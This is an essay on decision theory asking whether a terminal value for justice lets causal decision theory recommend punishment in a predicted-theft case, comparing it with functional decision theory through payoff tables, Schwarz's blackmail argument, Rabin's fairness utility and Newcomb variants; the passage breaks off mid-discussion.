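# Can a value for justice rescue causal decision theory in the costly punishment case?

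## Causal decision theory and the costly punishment case

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. It is one of the two standard theories of rational choice in philosophy, and much of economics assumes it. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s in response to puzzles in which someone predicts an agent's choice before she makes it. The costly punishment case is a puzzle of this kind. A thief predicts how a victim would respond to a theft, and steals only if he expects her not to punish him. Once he has stolen, punishing him would only make the victim worse off. Under CDT, she should therefore let the theft pass, so thieves who know that she follows CDT steal from her. One defence of CDT is that a victim who values justice for its own sake would punish the thief, and that punishing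 would be rational for her under CDT.

### Utility and causal consequences

A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much an agent prefers it. Those preferences can reflect anything the agent cares about, not only her own gain. In an exercise from *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), two players each give a referee $0, $300 or $600. The referee adds half as much again from his own money and splits the total equally between them. A player who wants money does best by contributing nothing, whatever the other player does. The exercise also describes a player with a grudge, who ranks outcomes by how much the referee loses. He does best by contributing the full $600, whatever the other player does, even though he ends up $150 poorer if he alone contributes. These two kinds of player face the same rules and the same sums of money, but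 they act in opposite ways because their utility functions differ.

Philosophers call something a terminal (or intrinsic) value if an agent wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental value if she wants it because it brings about something else she wants. Punishing a thief could be either. One victim might want it in order to prevent the next theft, while another might want it simply because the thief deserves it. The victim in the costly punishment case starts out caring only about her own gains and losses, so punishment can matter to her only as a means.

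Agents seldom know which outcome an act will lead to, so decision theorists rank acts by expected utility. This is an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability if the agent performs the act. The words "if the agent performs the act" hide a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence for heads on the next, but does nothing to produce it. An act can likewise be evidence for a good outcome without helping to bring it about, and CDT gives no credit for evidence alone. Its formula is:

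EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | do(a)) is the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent did a. The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), it sets the act to a chosen value, recalculates everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves the rest of the agent's beliefs unchanged. To apply the formula, the agent takes the world as it believes it to be, given all it has observed, and for each possible act changes only what it does and follows the effects forward. It then chooses the act that leads to the best result on average.

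Other versions of causal decision theory include David Lewis's from 1981, which averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the versions agree whenever a case meets their background assumptions. The choice between them makes no difference in the punishment case.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, made the causal restriction famous. An agent may take an opaque box, or take it together with a transparent box that holds £1,000. A predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, calculates that an agent who is 95 percent confident in the prediction can expect £950,000 from taking one box and £51,000 from taking both. CDT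 still recommends taking both, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and taking both adds £1,000 to whatever is in it.

### The payoffs

A potential offender and a potential victim meet once. If the offender does not steal, both get 0. If he steals, he gains 10 and the victim loses 50. She can then punish him, which takes another 5 from her and 30 from him.

| What happens | Victim | Offender |
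|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, no punishment | −50 | +10 |
| Theft, then punishment | −55 | −20 |

The victim's figures are her material payoff, meaning her gains and losses alone, and at this stage her utility function contains nothing else.

Before deciding, the offender reads the victim's disposition. He predicts whether she would punish a theft, and he is right 95 percent of the time about punishers and non-punishers alike. Half of all victims are punishers. Out of 1,000 victims, then, he correctly picks out 475 of the 500 non-punishers, and he mistakes 25 punishers for non-punishers. When he believes that a victim will let a theft pass, he is right in 475 cases out of 500, which is again 95 percent. The same holds in the other direction. His expected returns from stealing are:

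- from a predicted non-punisher, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5
- from a predicted punisher, 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−20) = −18.5

Leaving a victim alone brings him 0. He therefore steals when he predicts no punishment, and only then.

Suppose a victim has just discovered a theft. The loss of 50 and the offender's prediction are both in the past, so her choice can't change either. Her total is −55 if she punishes and −50 if she does nothing, so under CDT she should not punish. The verdict would be the same if she had to settle her response after the offender had made his prediction but before she learned whether he had stolen. If t is her probability that he has stolen, punishing any theft gives −55t and letting it pass gives −50t, so punishing is worse whenever t is above zero.

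Yet punishers fare far better. A non-punisher loses 50 whenever the offender correctly predicts that she won't punish, so she expects 0.95 × (−50) = −47.5. A punisher suffers a theft only when the offender misreads her, and she then loses another 5 by punishing him, so she expects 0.05 × (−55) = −2.75. The disposition to punish therefore improves her expected outcome by 44.75, about nine times what she loses by punishing once. A CDT follower lacks this disposition, and an offender who knows her theory and what she cares about can work out in advance that she won't punish.

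These figures are consistent. The comparison of −50 with −55 is between the acts open to a victim after a theft, while the comparison of −47.5 with −2.75 is between kinds of victim, and most victims of the punishing kind never lose anything. A defender of CDT can accept both comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the corresponding position on Newcomb's problem, that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition and still irrational to act on it. One point in dispute is whether declining to punish is a mistake at all.

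The case holds across a wide range of numbers. If half of all victims punish, the offender has reason to act on his reading whenever its accuracy exceeds two thirds, and punishers then do better than non-punishers. At lower accuracy, he does best to steal from no one, because the risk of robbing a misread punisher outweighs the gain. With 95 percent accuracy, the pattern holds for any share of punishers between roughly 2.6 and 90.5 percent. If punishers are scarcer than that, most of the people he takes for punishers are misread non-punishers, and he steals from everyone. If they are more common, he steals from no one, so the few non-punishers are protected by the punishers around them.

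### What the stipulations shut out

The case stipulates no repetition, reputation, onlookers or binding commitment. Each condition rules out one way that punishing, or arranging to punish, could cause good effects. If any condition is dropped, CDT may well recommend what the punisher does, in which case the example is no longer a problem for the theory.

If the same offender might return, punishing him today could cause him to stay away tomorrow. Since punishment costs 5 and a theft costs 50, CDT recommends punishing if it would lower the probability of one later theft by more than ten percentage points. This deterrence fails if both parties know which meeting will be their last. CDT advises against punishing at that meeting, whatever has happened before, so punishing at the second-to-last meeting cannot deter a theft at the last. CDT therefore advises against punishing there too, and the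 same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, back to the first. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an online primer, describes the same reasoning in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times.

Reputation has a similar effect through other potential offenders. If they will hear that the victim punished, punishing protects her against all of them, and that protection may be worth more to her than the 5 she loses. Her punishing would then show only that CDT can recommend accepting a loss now for a larger benefit later.

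Onlookers matter even if no future thief is among them. A neighbour who watches may admire the victim, avoid her or help her, and CDT counts these effects of punishing. If the onlookers' approval were worth more than 5 to her, it would reverse CDT's verdict even if punishing deterred nobody.

A binding commitment moves the victim's decision to an earlier time. Suppose she could hire an agent who punishes thieves on her behalf and whom she cannot call off. If she signs the contract before the offender reads her, signing causes him to predict punishment, so CDT recommends signing and paying up to 44.75 to do so. Signing is worthless to her once he has read her. If she is already bound, she has no decision left to make after the theft, so she cannot follow CDT's advice not to punish. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise observe that a follower of CDT would pay to be able to bind herself to refuse blackmail.

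Few real victims satisfy all four conditions. Arbital acknowledges this about its own examples, since real institutions play repeated games and have reputations to lose, but argues that other people's attempts to simulate one's reasoning can still be part of the situation. The four conditions exclude everything else, so only the offender's prediction of what the victim would do can protect her, and she can no longer influence that prediction by the time she acts.

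### Threats that nobody would carry out

Game theorists have studied the same structure as the problem of non-credible threats, which the person making them would have no interest in carrying out. If the victim announces that she punishes thieves, an offender who knows her payoffs and believes she is rational will ignore the announcement.

The announcement is nevertheless compatible with the most common kind of equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. The theft game has two Nash equilibria that involve no randomising. In one, the offender steals and the victim lets it pass. In the other, the victim plans to punish any theft, and the offender doesn't steal. He would lose 20 by stealing, and she would gain nothing by dropping her plan, because she never has to carry it out.

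Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, to exclude equilibria of this sort. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines it formally. A subgame consists of a decision point and everything that could follow it. A combination of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it yields a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. The victim's decision after a theft is a subgame in which only she moves. Letting the theft pass gives her −50 there and punishing gives her −55, so the equilibrium in which she plans to punish is not subgame perfect.

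One finds subgame perfect equilibria by backward induction, which starts at a last decision, replaces it with the payoffs of the mover's best option, and repeats this one step earlier. In the theft game, the victim's best option at the end is to do nothing, so stealing is worth 10 to the offender, and he steals. The tutorial proves that a finite game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium if, whenever a player moves, no two endings that are still possible give her the same payoff. The theft game meets that condition, so theft without punishment is its only subgame perfect equilibrium.

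CDT's advice to the victim is the last step of this induction, and Arbital traces the standard economic treatment of such games to CDT. But the offender in the textbook game cannot observe the victim's disposition. He infers her response from her payoffs and the assumption that she is rational, so being disposed to punish would not protect her if he couldn't distinguish her from other victims. In the costly punishment case, he has evidence about this particular victim, so her disposition benefits her. The textbook solution also has a mixed record as a description of behaviour. According to the tutorial, people in experiments often fail to play it in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a good and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing.

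### How functional decision theory reaches the opposite verdict

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the theory that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept expected utility and changed what the agent imagines varying. In simplified notation, with D for her decision procedure and x for what she has observed, the formula is:

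EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(D(x) = a)) × U(o)

CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act, whereas FDT intervenes on D(x), her procedure's answer to the input x, and lets everything that depends on that answer change with it. Two calculators working out the same sum on opposite sides of the globe illustrate this dependence. No signal passes between them, but it would be foolish to imagine one correctly displaying a different total while the other stayed the same. A predictor who models an agent's reasoning is like the second calculator.

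Let x be the discovery of a theft. If the victim's procedure outputs "punish" for x, an offender who predicts this correctly does not steal. With probability 0.05 he predicts wrongly and steals, leaving her with a utility of −55, so the expected utility of this output is −2.75. If her procedure outputs "let it pass", he steals with probability 0.95, and the expected utility is −47.5. Under FDT, she should therefore punish.

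The advice holds for a victim who already knows of the theft. She is one of the unlucky 5 percent, and following FDT leaves her at −55 when she could have had −50. She accepts the extra loss because her answer affects both the offender's prediction and her own conduct, and "punish" is the better answer across all the ways the encounter could have gone. In effect, FDT assesses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred formulation ranges over policies explicitly, and Arbital gives a formula that selects the best policy first and then applies it to what the agent has seen. The victim here chooses in only one situation, so the two formulations agree.

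The closest published parallel is a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will release a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim (and as much to the blackmailer), unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts payment. CDT recommends paying, since by then paying $1,000 prevents a much larger loss, and blackmailers who know this target followers of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer err, so that with probability 0.0009 she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. Refusing now costs $900 on average, against $1,000 for paying, and FDT recommends refusing even after the blackmail letter arrives. On these figures, FDT would recommend paying if the error rate were above 0.1 percent. So FDT does not always recommend standing firm. It favours punishing in the theft case because the offender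 predicts the victim's response accurately enough and the victim loses much less by punishing than from the theft.

Evidential decision theory, CDT's traditional rival, would not help the victim either. It ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them, and a victim who already knows of the theft would learn from punishing the thief only that she had lost another 5. Yudkowsky and Soares find that the two theories also agree in Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 on reaching town. A follower of either theory would refuse to pay once in town, so the driver leaves her in the desert.

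Under FDT, the victim should punish only if the offender predicts her by working out, at least roughly, how she would decide. If he went by a birthmark that was more common among punishers, his prediction would not depend on her decision, and she should save the 5 under FDT, as under CDT. Telling these situations apart in general is an unsolved problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody yet has a satisfactory method for working out what depends on a procedure's output.

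The offender must also take his prediction as given and respond to it in his own interest. Arbital describes a cleverer opponent, who simulates the victim's choice of policy and threatens to ruin both sides unless she surrenders completely. Under the formulas written down so far, she surrenders, although their proponents think she should not. A thief who resolved to steal no matter what he foresaw would pose a similar problem. The costly punishment case excludes such a thief by assuming that the offender steals only when he expects to profit.

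That ordinary, self-interested offender cares what the victim would do, but not why. FDT leads the victim to punish by changing how she evaluates her options. If seeing a thief punished were worth more than 5 to her for its own sake, a victim who follows CDT would punish too, and offenders would mostly leave her alone. Does a value for justice therefore remove the problem?

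## The proposal to give the agent a value for justice

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a value for justice does rescue causal decision theory, at least for practical purposes, in his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*. Most of the post criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which Schwarz had refereed for a philosophy journal. The proposal takes up only a few sentences, and he refers readers to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for fuller versions.

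His main example is blackmail. Stormy has found out about an indiscretion Donald committed. If she demands hush money and he refuses, the public learns of both the indiscretion and the blackmail, and Donald and Stormy both suffer. Donald would lose less by paying. Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If she knew that he would refuse however much he would suffer, she would leave him alone. Donald is in much the same position as the theft victim, except that the worst has not happened yet and his refusal would cause it.

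Schwarz holds that a selfish Donald should pay. In the starkest version of the case, a single payment of $1 would save the victim from ruin. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, so even someone who would refuse may receive a demand. The victim is also certain he will never face such a situation again, so refusing could not deter later blackmailers. Defenders of FDT point out that blackmailers seldom approach people who refuse. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already received a demand, because no choice he makes can undo it.

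Schwarz then supposes that Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit to her. Donald now prefers the consequences of refusing, so CDT recommends refusing, and if Stormy predicts this, she has no reason to blackmail him. Schwarz's trick is "to tweak the agents' utility function" while keeping CDT's way of working out the probabilities of outcomes, which FDT replaces.

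The same change works in the theft case. If the victim wants thieves to suffer for what they do, and this matters more to her than the 5 she loses by punishing, CDT recommends punishing. Her expected material payoff is then −2.75, the same as that of an agent who follows FDT.

A victim who values justice still makes a decision after the theft, and makes it as CDT requires. A victim bound by the contract discussed earlier would instead blindly execute a plan, as Schwarz puts it in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*.

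Critics replied that an agent with a new utility function faces a new decision problem. In a later online exchange, Schwarz agreed and said that this was the point. He argued that in many realistic situations, agents who care about other people and their own integrity tend to do better for themselves than pure egoists. If he were building an agent to do well for itself, he would therefore give it such values rather than make it follow FDT.

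### Psychology, design and vindication

The argument could support three claims of very different strength. The psychological claim is that people have values such as pride, loyalty and a wish to see wrongdoers punished. The design claim is that anyone who builds an agent should give it such values, because the agent will do better with them. The vindication claim is that these values rescue CDT from the objection based on the costly punishment case.

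The psychological claim appears in an April 2023 comment under Schwarz's post on binding, apparently written by Schwarz. According to the comment, problems like Newcomb's might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison, but real people also care about the other person in a prisoner's dilemma, about integrity and morality, about their reputation, and about punishing those who make unfair offers. The comment gives no data for this, though few readers would deny it. People often want a good reputation for what it brings them, but that can't motivate the victim in the theft case. The case stipulates that nobody will ever hear what she did, so only a terminal value can move her to punish.

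Schwarz says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. Economists had explored a similar idea long before. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) developed a model in which people's tastes depend on how well those tastes solve certain market failures. People can avoid these failures only by binding themselves to acts that will later seem unattractive. Frank's example is blushing. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but where people need to trust one another, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage.

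Claims about how to design an agent don't settle what the agent should do once it exists, and people disagree about whether such claims belong to decision theory. In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic of FDT holds that decision theories concern which decisions are sensible, and that desirable dispositions and the programming of AI are separate subjects. A respondent calls this restriction tendentious, a way of winning by definition. If the critic is right, the restriction counts against Schwarz's design claim as much as against FDT, because showing that an engineer should build a vengeful CDT agent would have no bearing on whether CDT is the correct theory of rational choice.

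Schwarz brings in the altered values to answer an evolutionary argument against CDT, and does not make the vindication claim. According to the argument, situations like blackmail have arguably come up often in our evolutionary history, and people who refuse to pay do better in them, so one might expect evolution to have favoured people who make the choices that CDT condemns. Schwarz replies that evolution could instead have produced people who refuse by shaping what they want, while leaving them to choose as CDT recommends. He grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, but denies that this makes FDT correct.

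Schwarz therefore has no new advice for the original victim, who cares only about her own gains and losses. He thinks she should let the theft go unpunished, as CDT recommends. Someone who wants to use the value for justice to vindicate CDT needs the further premise that CDT's good advice to a victim who values justice answers an objection about a victim who doesn't. Schwarz does not supply this premise.

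### A bonus for punishing or a penalty for unpunished wrongs

Schwarz gives no formula for pride or vengefulness. In the theft case, there are two simple ways to add a justice term to the victim's utility. A bonus raises her utility by a fixed amount when she punishes a thief, and a penalty lowers it by a fixed amount when a theft goes unpunished. The table gives her utility with bonuses and penalties of 8 and 60.

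| What happens | Material payoff | Bonus of 8 | Penalty of 8 | Bonus of 60 | Penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, no punishment | −50 | −50 | −58 | −50 | −110 |
| Theft, then punishment | −55 | −47 | −55 | +5 | −55 |

Once a theft has happened, both forms lead the victim to the same act. With a bonus of b, punishing gives −55 + b and letting the theft pass gives −50, so she punishes if b is greater than 5. With a penalty of p, punishing gives −55 and letting the theft pass gives −50 − p, so she punishes if p is greater than 5. The forms differ in how she values a theft compared with no theft, which affects what she does beforehand.

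A bonus above 55 makes theft attractive to her. With a bonus of 60, she ends up at +5 if she is robbed and punishes the thief, compared with 0 if nobody robs her. She would therefore leave her door unlocked and give up as much as 5 to be robbed. She would also want to seem meek, because an offender who correctly predicts that she will punish stays away. Seeming meek would undermine the protection that the value was supposed to give her.

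Smaller bonuses distort her choices too. Suppose a thief is certain to rob her unless she buys a lock for 50, and the theft and punishment together would cost her 55 in material terms. With a bonus of 8, a punished theft is worth −47 to her, so she declines the lock and ends up 5 poorer than if she had bought it. With a penalty of 8, she compares −50 with −55 and buys the lock.

The penalty never makes theft attractive to her, since a punished theft is worth −55 however large the penalty is. If she always manages to punish, she never incurs the penalty, and her utility equals her material payoff in every outcome that occurs. But if the thief escapes, a penalty of 60 lowers her utility from −50 to −110 and gains her nothing. She would also spend up to the size of the penalty on punishing, so a very large penalty could ruin her over a small theft.

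Economists who model fairness have faced the same choice. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, proposed a utility function for people who help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. To a player's material payoff, it adds the following product:

(how kindly the other player treats her) × (1 + how kindly she treats him)

Kindness is negative when someone gives the other less than an equitable share, and its minimum is −1. Rabin notes that one could drop the "1 +" without affecting behaviour. But then multiplying one unkindness by another would give a positive number, so revenge would raise a mistreated player's utility above her material payoff. With the "1 +", the product is negative for a mistreated player and rises to zero only if she retaliates as harshly as possible, so revenge can at best remove a penalty. Rabin chose this version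 because he considered it more realistic. In his account, people who are treated badly come away bitter, and revenge only partly makes up for the loss.

Players in his model also judge one another by comparing what each did with what he could have done, so they owe no gratitude to someone who had no choice but to help. A victim with a justice term must likewise distinguish a theft from an accident in which she loses the same 50. The distinction is easy to make in the theft case, because the offender could have left her alone but took her property for a gain of 10.

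### How a justice term differs from choosing a policy

Adding a justice term to CDT gives the same advice as FDT in the theft case as it stands, but for different reasons, and small changes to the case make their advice differ. One victim, Cora, follows CDT and assigns a penalty of 8 to unpunished thefts. Another, Paula, has no justice term. She works out which policy has the highest expected material payoff and follows it, as FDT recommends in this case.

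| Situation | Cora: punish or let it pass | Paula: punish or let it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | −55 or −58: punishes | −2.75 or −47.5: punishes |
| Punishing costs 10 | −60 or −58: lets it pass | −3 or −47.5: punishes |
| Offender steals whatever he predicts | −55 or −58: punishes | −55 or −50: lets it pass |

Cora's figures are utilities after a theft, while Paula's are expected material payoffs for the encounter as a whole.

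When the cost of punishing rises from 5 to 10, it exceeds the 8 that justice is worth to Cora, and she stops punishing. The offender can predict this, so he now robs her 95 percent of the time. Her expected material payoff falls to −47.5, the same as that of a victim who never cared about justice, so her value for justice no longer protects her. She is worse off than that victim in her own terms, because each unpunished theft counts as −58 for her, which makes her expected utility 0.95 × (−58) = −55.1.

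Paula keeps punishing, because she pays for punishment only when the offender misreads her. If punishing costs c, a policy of punishing has an expected payoff of −0.05 × (50 + c), and a policy of letting thefts pass has an expected payoff of −47.5. Punishing is therefore better whenever c is less than 900. At a cost of 899 she would still punish a theft of 50, because her policy loses 47.45 on average, slightly less than the 47.5 she would lose without it. This looks absurd if one considers only the day on which she punishes. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a recent defence of a modified FDT, accepts such losses because the policy that leads to them brings gains everywhere else.

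Ordinary people resemble Cora more than Paula. Rabin treats it as established that people become less willing to punish unkindness as the material cost rises. In his model, this happens because the kindness terms have a fixed maximum size, so large material stakes outweigh them, just as a cost of 10 outweighs Cora's penalty of 8.

The last row of the table reverses the contrast. This offender steals from everyone, so the victim's disposition does not protect her. Paula loses 55 if her policy is to punish and 50 if it is to let thefts pass, so she does not punish him. Cora does, because an unpunished theft is worse for her than losing another 5, and she does not care whether he would have responded to a threat. Her reaction will seem natural to someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment, but wasteful to someone who values punishment only as protection.

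If Paula cannot tell such offenders from the ones who respond to their predictions, her policy depends on how common they are. Let r be the share of offenders who steal regardless. Punishing lowers her payoff by 5 against each of them and raises her expected payoff by 44.75 against each of the others, so she does better by punishing if 5r is less than 44.75 × (1 − r). She therefore punishes as long as r is below about 90 percent, while Cora punishes at any value of r.

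A larger justice term, with a penalty of 900, would give Cora the same limit as Paula in the original case, but only if the offender is right 95 percent of the time. If he is right 90 percent of the time, a policy of punishing costs 0.1 × (50 + c) on average, where c is the cost of punishing, and a policy of letting thefts pass costs 45, so Paula stops punishing when c reaches 400. At 99 percent accuracy, she stops at 4,900. To match her, Cora would have to care more about justice when thieves are better at reading people, and not at all when they don't try to read anyone, which is not how anyone's sense of justice works. A fixed justice term can therefore reproduce FDT's advice in a particular case, but not when the costs and the offender's accuracy vary.

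### Which values the other cases would need

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT has the advantage of needing no ad hoc adjustment for each new problem. Schwarz's method does need a suitable value for each problem, and the obvious test of such a value is whether people could plausibly have it.

Refusing blackmail takes a stronger motive than punishing theft. A victim who punishes a thief gives up only another 5, so a modest value for justice is enough. A victim who refuses a blackmailer brings the threatened harm on himself, so he must value his pride at more than the difference between that harm and the payment. In Mechanical Blackmail, where exposure costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer demands $1,000, his pride would have to be worth more than $999,000. Some people may feel that strongly about submitting to a blackmailer, but it would be dangerous to design an agent that did.

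In Parfit's hitchhiker, the stranded traveller needs to be someone who will pay $1,000 once she is in town. A wish to punish wrongdoers won't help her, since the driver has done nothing wrong. She needs to care about keeping her word or repaying a kindness. If breaking her promise would trouble her more than losing $1,000, she pays under CDT, and a driver who can read her face takes her to town. From the other side of the debate, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* raises the similar possibility that a human traveller who can't fake trustworthiness may still be able to become willing to pay by concentrating on her gratitude to the driver.

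This is probably the most plausible of the added values. Most people feel bound by a promise to someone who has saved their life, and $1,000 is a small sum compared with what the driver has done for them. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online reference page, points out that being willing to pay is worthwhile even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, provided that the traveller values the improvement in her chances at more than $1,000. If she values her life at $1,000,000, any improvement of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

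The prisoner's dilemma with a twin calls for concern for someone else's welfare. In Schwarz's version, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each spends 5 years in prison, and if both stay silent, each spends 1 year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Twinky cannot influence her clone, and confessing shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does, so CDT recommends confessing. Since the clone reasons the same way, both serve 5 years.

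Schwarz proposes that Twinky should care about her clone's prison term as much as her own, so that she wants to minimize the combined total. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if Twinky stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. Schwarz calls silence the dominant option, but with these prison terms it is only weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than confessing and sometimes better. CDT still recommends silence as long as Twinky thinks there is some chance that her clone will stay silent.

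If Twinky cares less about her clone's years in prison than about her own, the advice depends on what she expects the clone to do. Suppose that a year of the clone's sentence counts half as much to her as a year of her own. If the clone stays silent, staying silent is as bad for Twinky as 1.5 years of her own and confessing is as bad as 5, so she should stay silent. If the clone confesses, staying silent is as bad as 10 years and confessing is as bad as 7.5, so she should confess. She should therefore stay silent only if she thinks the clone is more than about 42 percent likely to do so. If two such twins each expect the other to confess, both confess, and their expectations are correct. Few people care exactly as much about another person's years in prison as about their own, although someone might if that person were a sister or a child.

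These demands depend heavily on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma, each twin receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. Whatever her twin does, a player who cooperates gives up $1,000 and makes her twin $1,000,000 richer. CDT therefore recommends cooperating to anyone who values a dollar for her twin more than a tenth of a cent for herself. Nearly everyone cares about others that much, at least when they don't dislike them.

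To be protected in all these cases, an agent thus seems to need a desire for revenge on thieves and blackmailers, a sense of obligation towards rescuers, and goodwill towards twins. A defender could reply that these all belong to one familiar kind of person, who treats people as they treat her. Rabin's utility function describes roughly such a person with one formula, but it does not guarantee that twins cooperate. In his analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the stakes are small enough, because each player wants to repay the other's kindness. But mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes, because each then sees the other as unkind and wants to hurt her. To be sure of cooperating, each twin needs goodwill towards the other even before the other has shown any.

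Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is the hardest case for the method. The left box contains $1,000, and a demon has put $1,000,000 in the right box only if it predicted that the participant would take that box alone. She can see what is in each box before she chooses, unlike in the original problem. Under CDT, she should take both boxes whatever she sees. Almost everyone who takes only the right box leaves with $1,000,000, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000.

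*Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes the hitchhiker case as structurally similar to this one if the traveller values her life at $1,000,000. In both, the agent can see that she has the large benefit, which she has because someone predicted that she would give up $1,000. But the traveller owes the $1,000, because she promised it to a person who helped her. The participant has promised nothing, and leaving the left box alone benefits nobody. She could follow CDT and still take one box only if her aversion to picking up money that is hers to take outweighed the $1,000.

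Perhaps she could feel grateful to the demon for the million and think it greedy to take the $1,000 too. Gratitude would give her a reason to leave the $1,000 when she sees that the right-hand box is full, but not when she sees that it is empty. She would then take only the right-hand box if it were full and both boxes if it were empty. Either prediction would therefore come true, and nothing about her would lead the demon to make the one that gets her the million. Gratitude would be enough if the demon considered only what she would do on seeing the million. Otherwise she would have to leave the $1,000 even when the right-hand box is empty, and it is hard to think of any ordinary value that would move her to do that.

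Schwarz does not try to find one. He concedes that his CDT agent who cares about others would still take both boxes, whether they are transparent or the right-hand one is opaque. He doesn't mind, because he aimed to design an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, where he thinks such situations practically never arise. If they are that rare, an engineer has a good reason to accept the result. But their rarity is no reason to think that taking both boxes is rational, which Schwarz believes on other grounds.

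A reader commenting on Schwarz's later post disputed that these situations are rare. The reader argued that people constantly assess others' character to decide how far to trust them, and that those who can be relied on not to abuse that trust do better, much like people who take one box. The comment about people's more complicated values was a reply to this argument. Such values help most in cases of trust between people, since someone who cares about honesty has a reason under CDT not to abuse that trust. So the reader may be right that problems with Newcomb's structure are common, and Schwarz may still be right that an agent with ordinary human values would seldom lose by following CDT. Neither point helps an agent who faces the demon's boxes and wants only money, as Schwarz stipulates that every participant does.

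## Why changing the utility function is called cheating

Whoever poses a decision problem sets the agent's values along with her options and beliefs. Schwarz stipulates that the participants in his version of the transparent boxes want only money. The victim in the costly punishment case also cares only about her own gains and losses by stipulation. According to critics of the justice defence, a defender who then gives the agent another value has replaced the problem with an easier one. One online critic of Schwarz points out that the chess computer Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win.

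"Cheating" is a blunt name for this. The word that critics use is "ad hoc", and they don't all apply it to the same thing. Schwarz's online critic applies it to his adjustments, because Twinky has to care about her clone's prison term while Donald has to be proud or vengeful. Arbital complains of "ad-hoc precommitment patches", which explain why people keep promises by binding them in advance and leave their values alone. In the discussion under a 2010 online essay, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, its author speaks of "the ad-hoc assumptions needed to salvage the utility function model". The label settles little, since a value that someone brings in to fit one case may still be a value the agent has. The argument behind the complaint would apply even to a justice term that was not ad hoc at all:

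1. A decision theory takes an agent's beliefs and values as inputs and returns an act.
2. A test of the theory must therefore hold those inputs fixed.
3. Adding a justice term changes the victim's values.
4. So the defence shows what CDT recommends to a different agent, and CDT's recommendation to the original victim still stands.

### Inputs and tests

Premise 1 is close to a definition. *Decision Theories* (2012), a primer from the online forum LessWrong, describes a decision theory as an algorithm that takes an agent's knowledge, goals and values and returns an action or a plan. The primer adds that the goals are often built into the algorithm. A chess program takes a position and returns a move without being told each time to try to win. An E. coli bacterium swims straight while conditions improve and changes direction more often when they get worse. If someone altered how often it turned,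 it would be hard to say whether its decision theory or its goals had changed. This difficulty doesn't arise for the victim, because the case states her values separately from the theory she follows.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives formulas for evidential, causal and functional decision theory that use the utility function U(o) in the same way and differ only in the probabilities they multiply it by. Evidential decision theory uses P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent did a, while CDT and FDT use their "do" probabilities. Adding a justice term changes U(o) but not the probabilities, which are the disputed part of CDT.

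Premise 2 applies an ordinary rule about testing. If a route planner sends drivers to the airport by a slow road, its maker can't defend it by showing that it finds the fastest way to the station. A fixed-utility test applies this rule to decision theories by comparing what they recommend to agents with the same utility function and beliefs.

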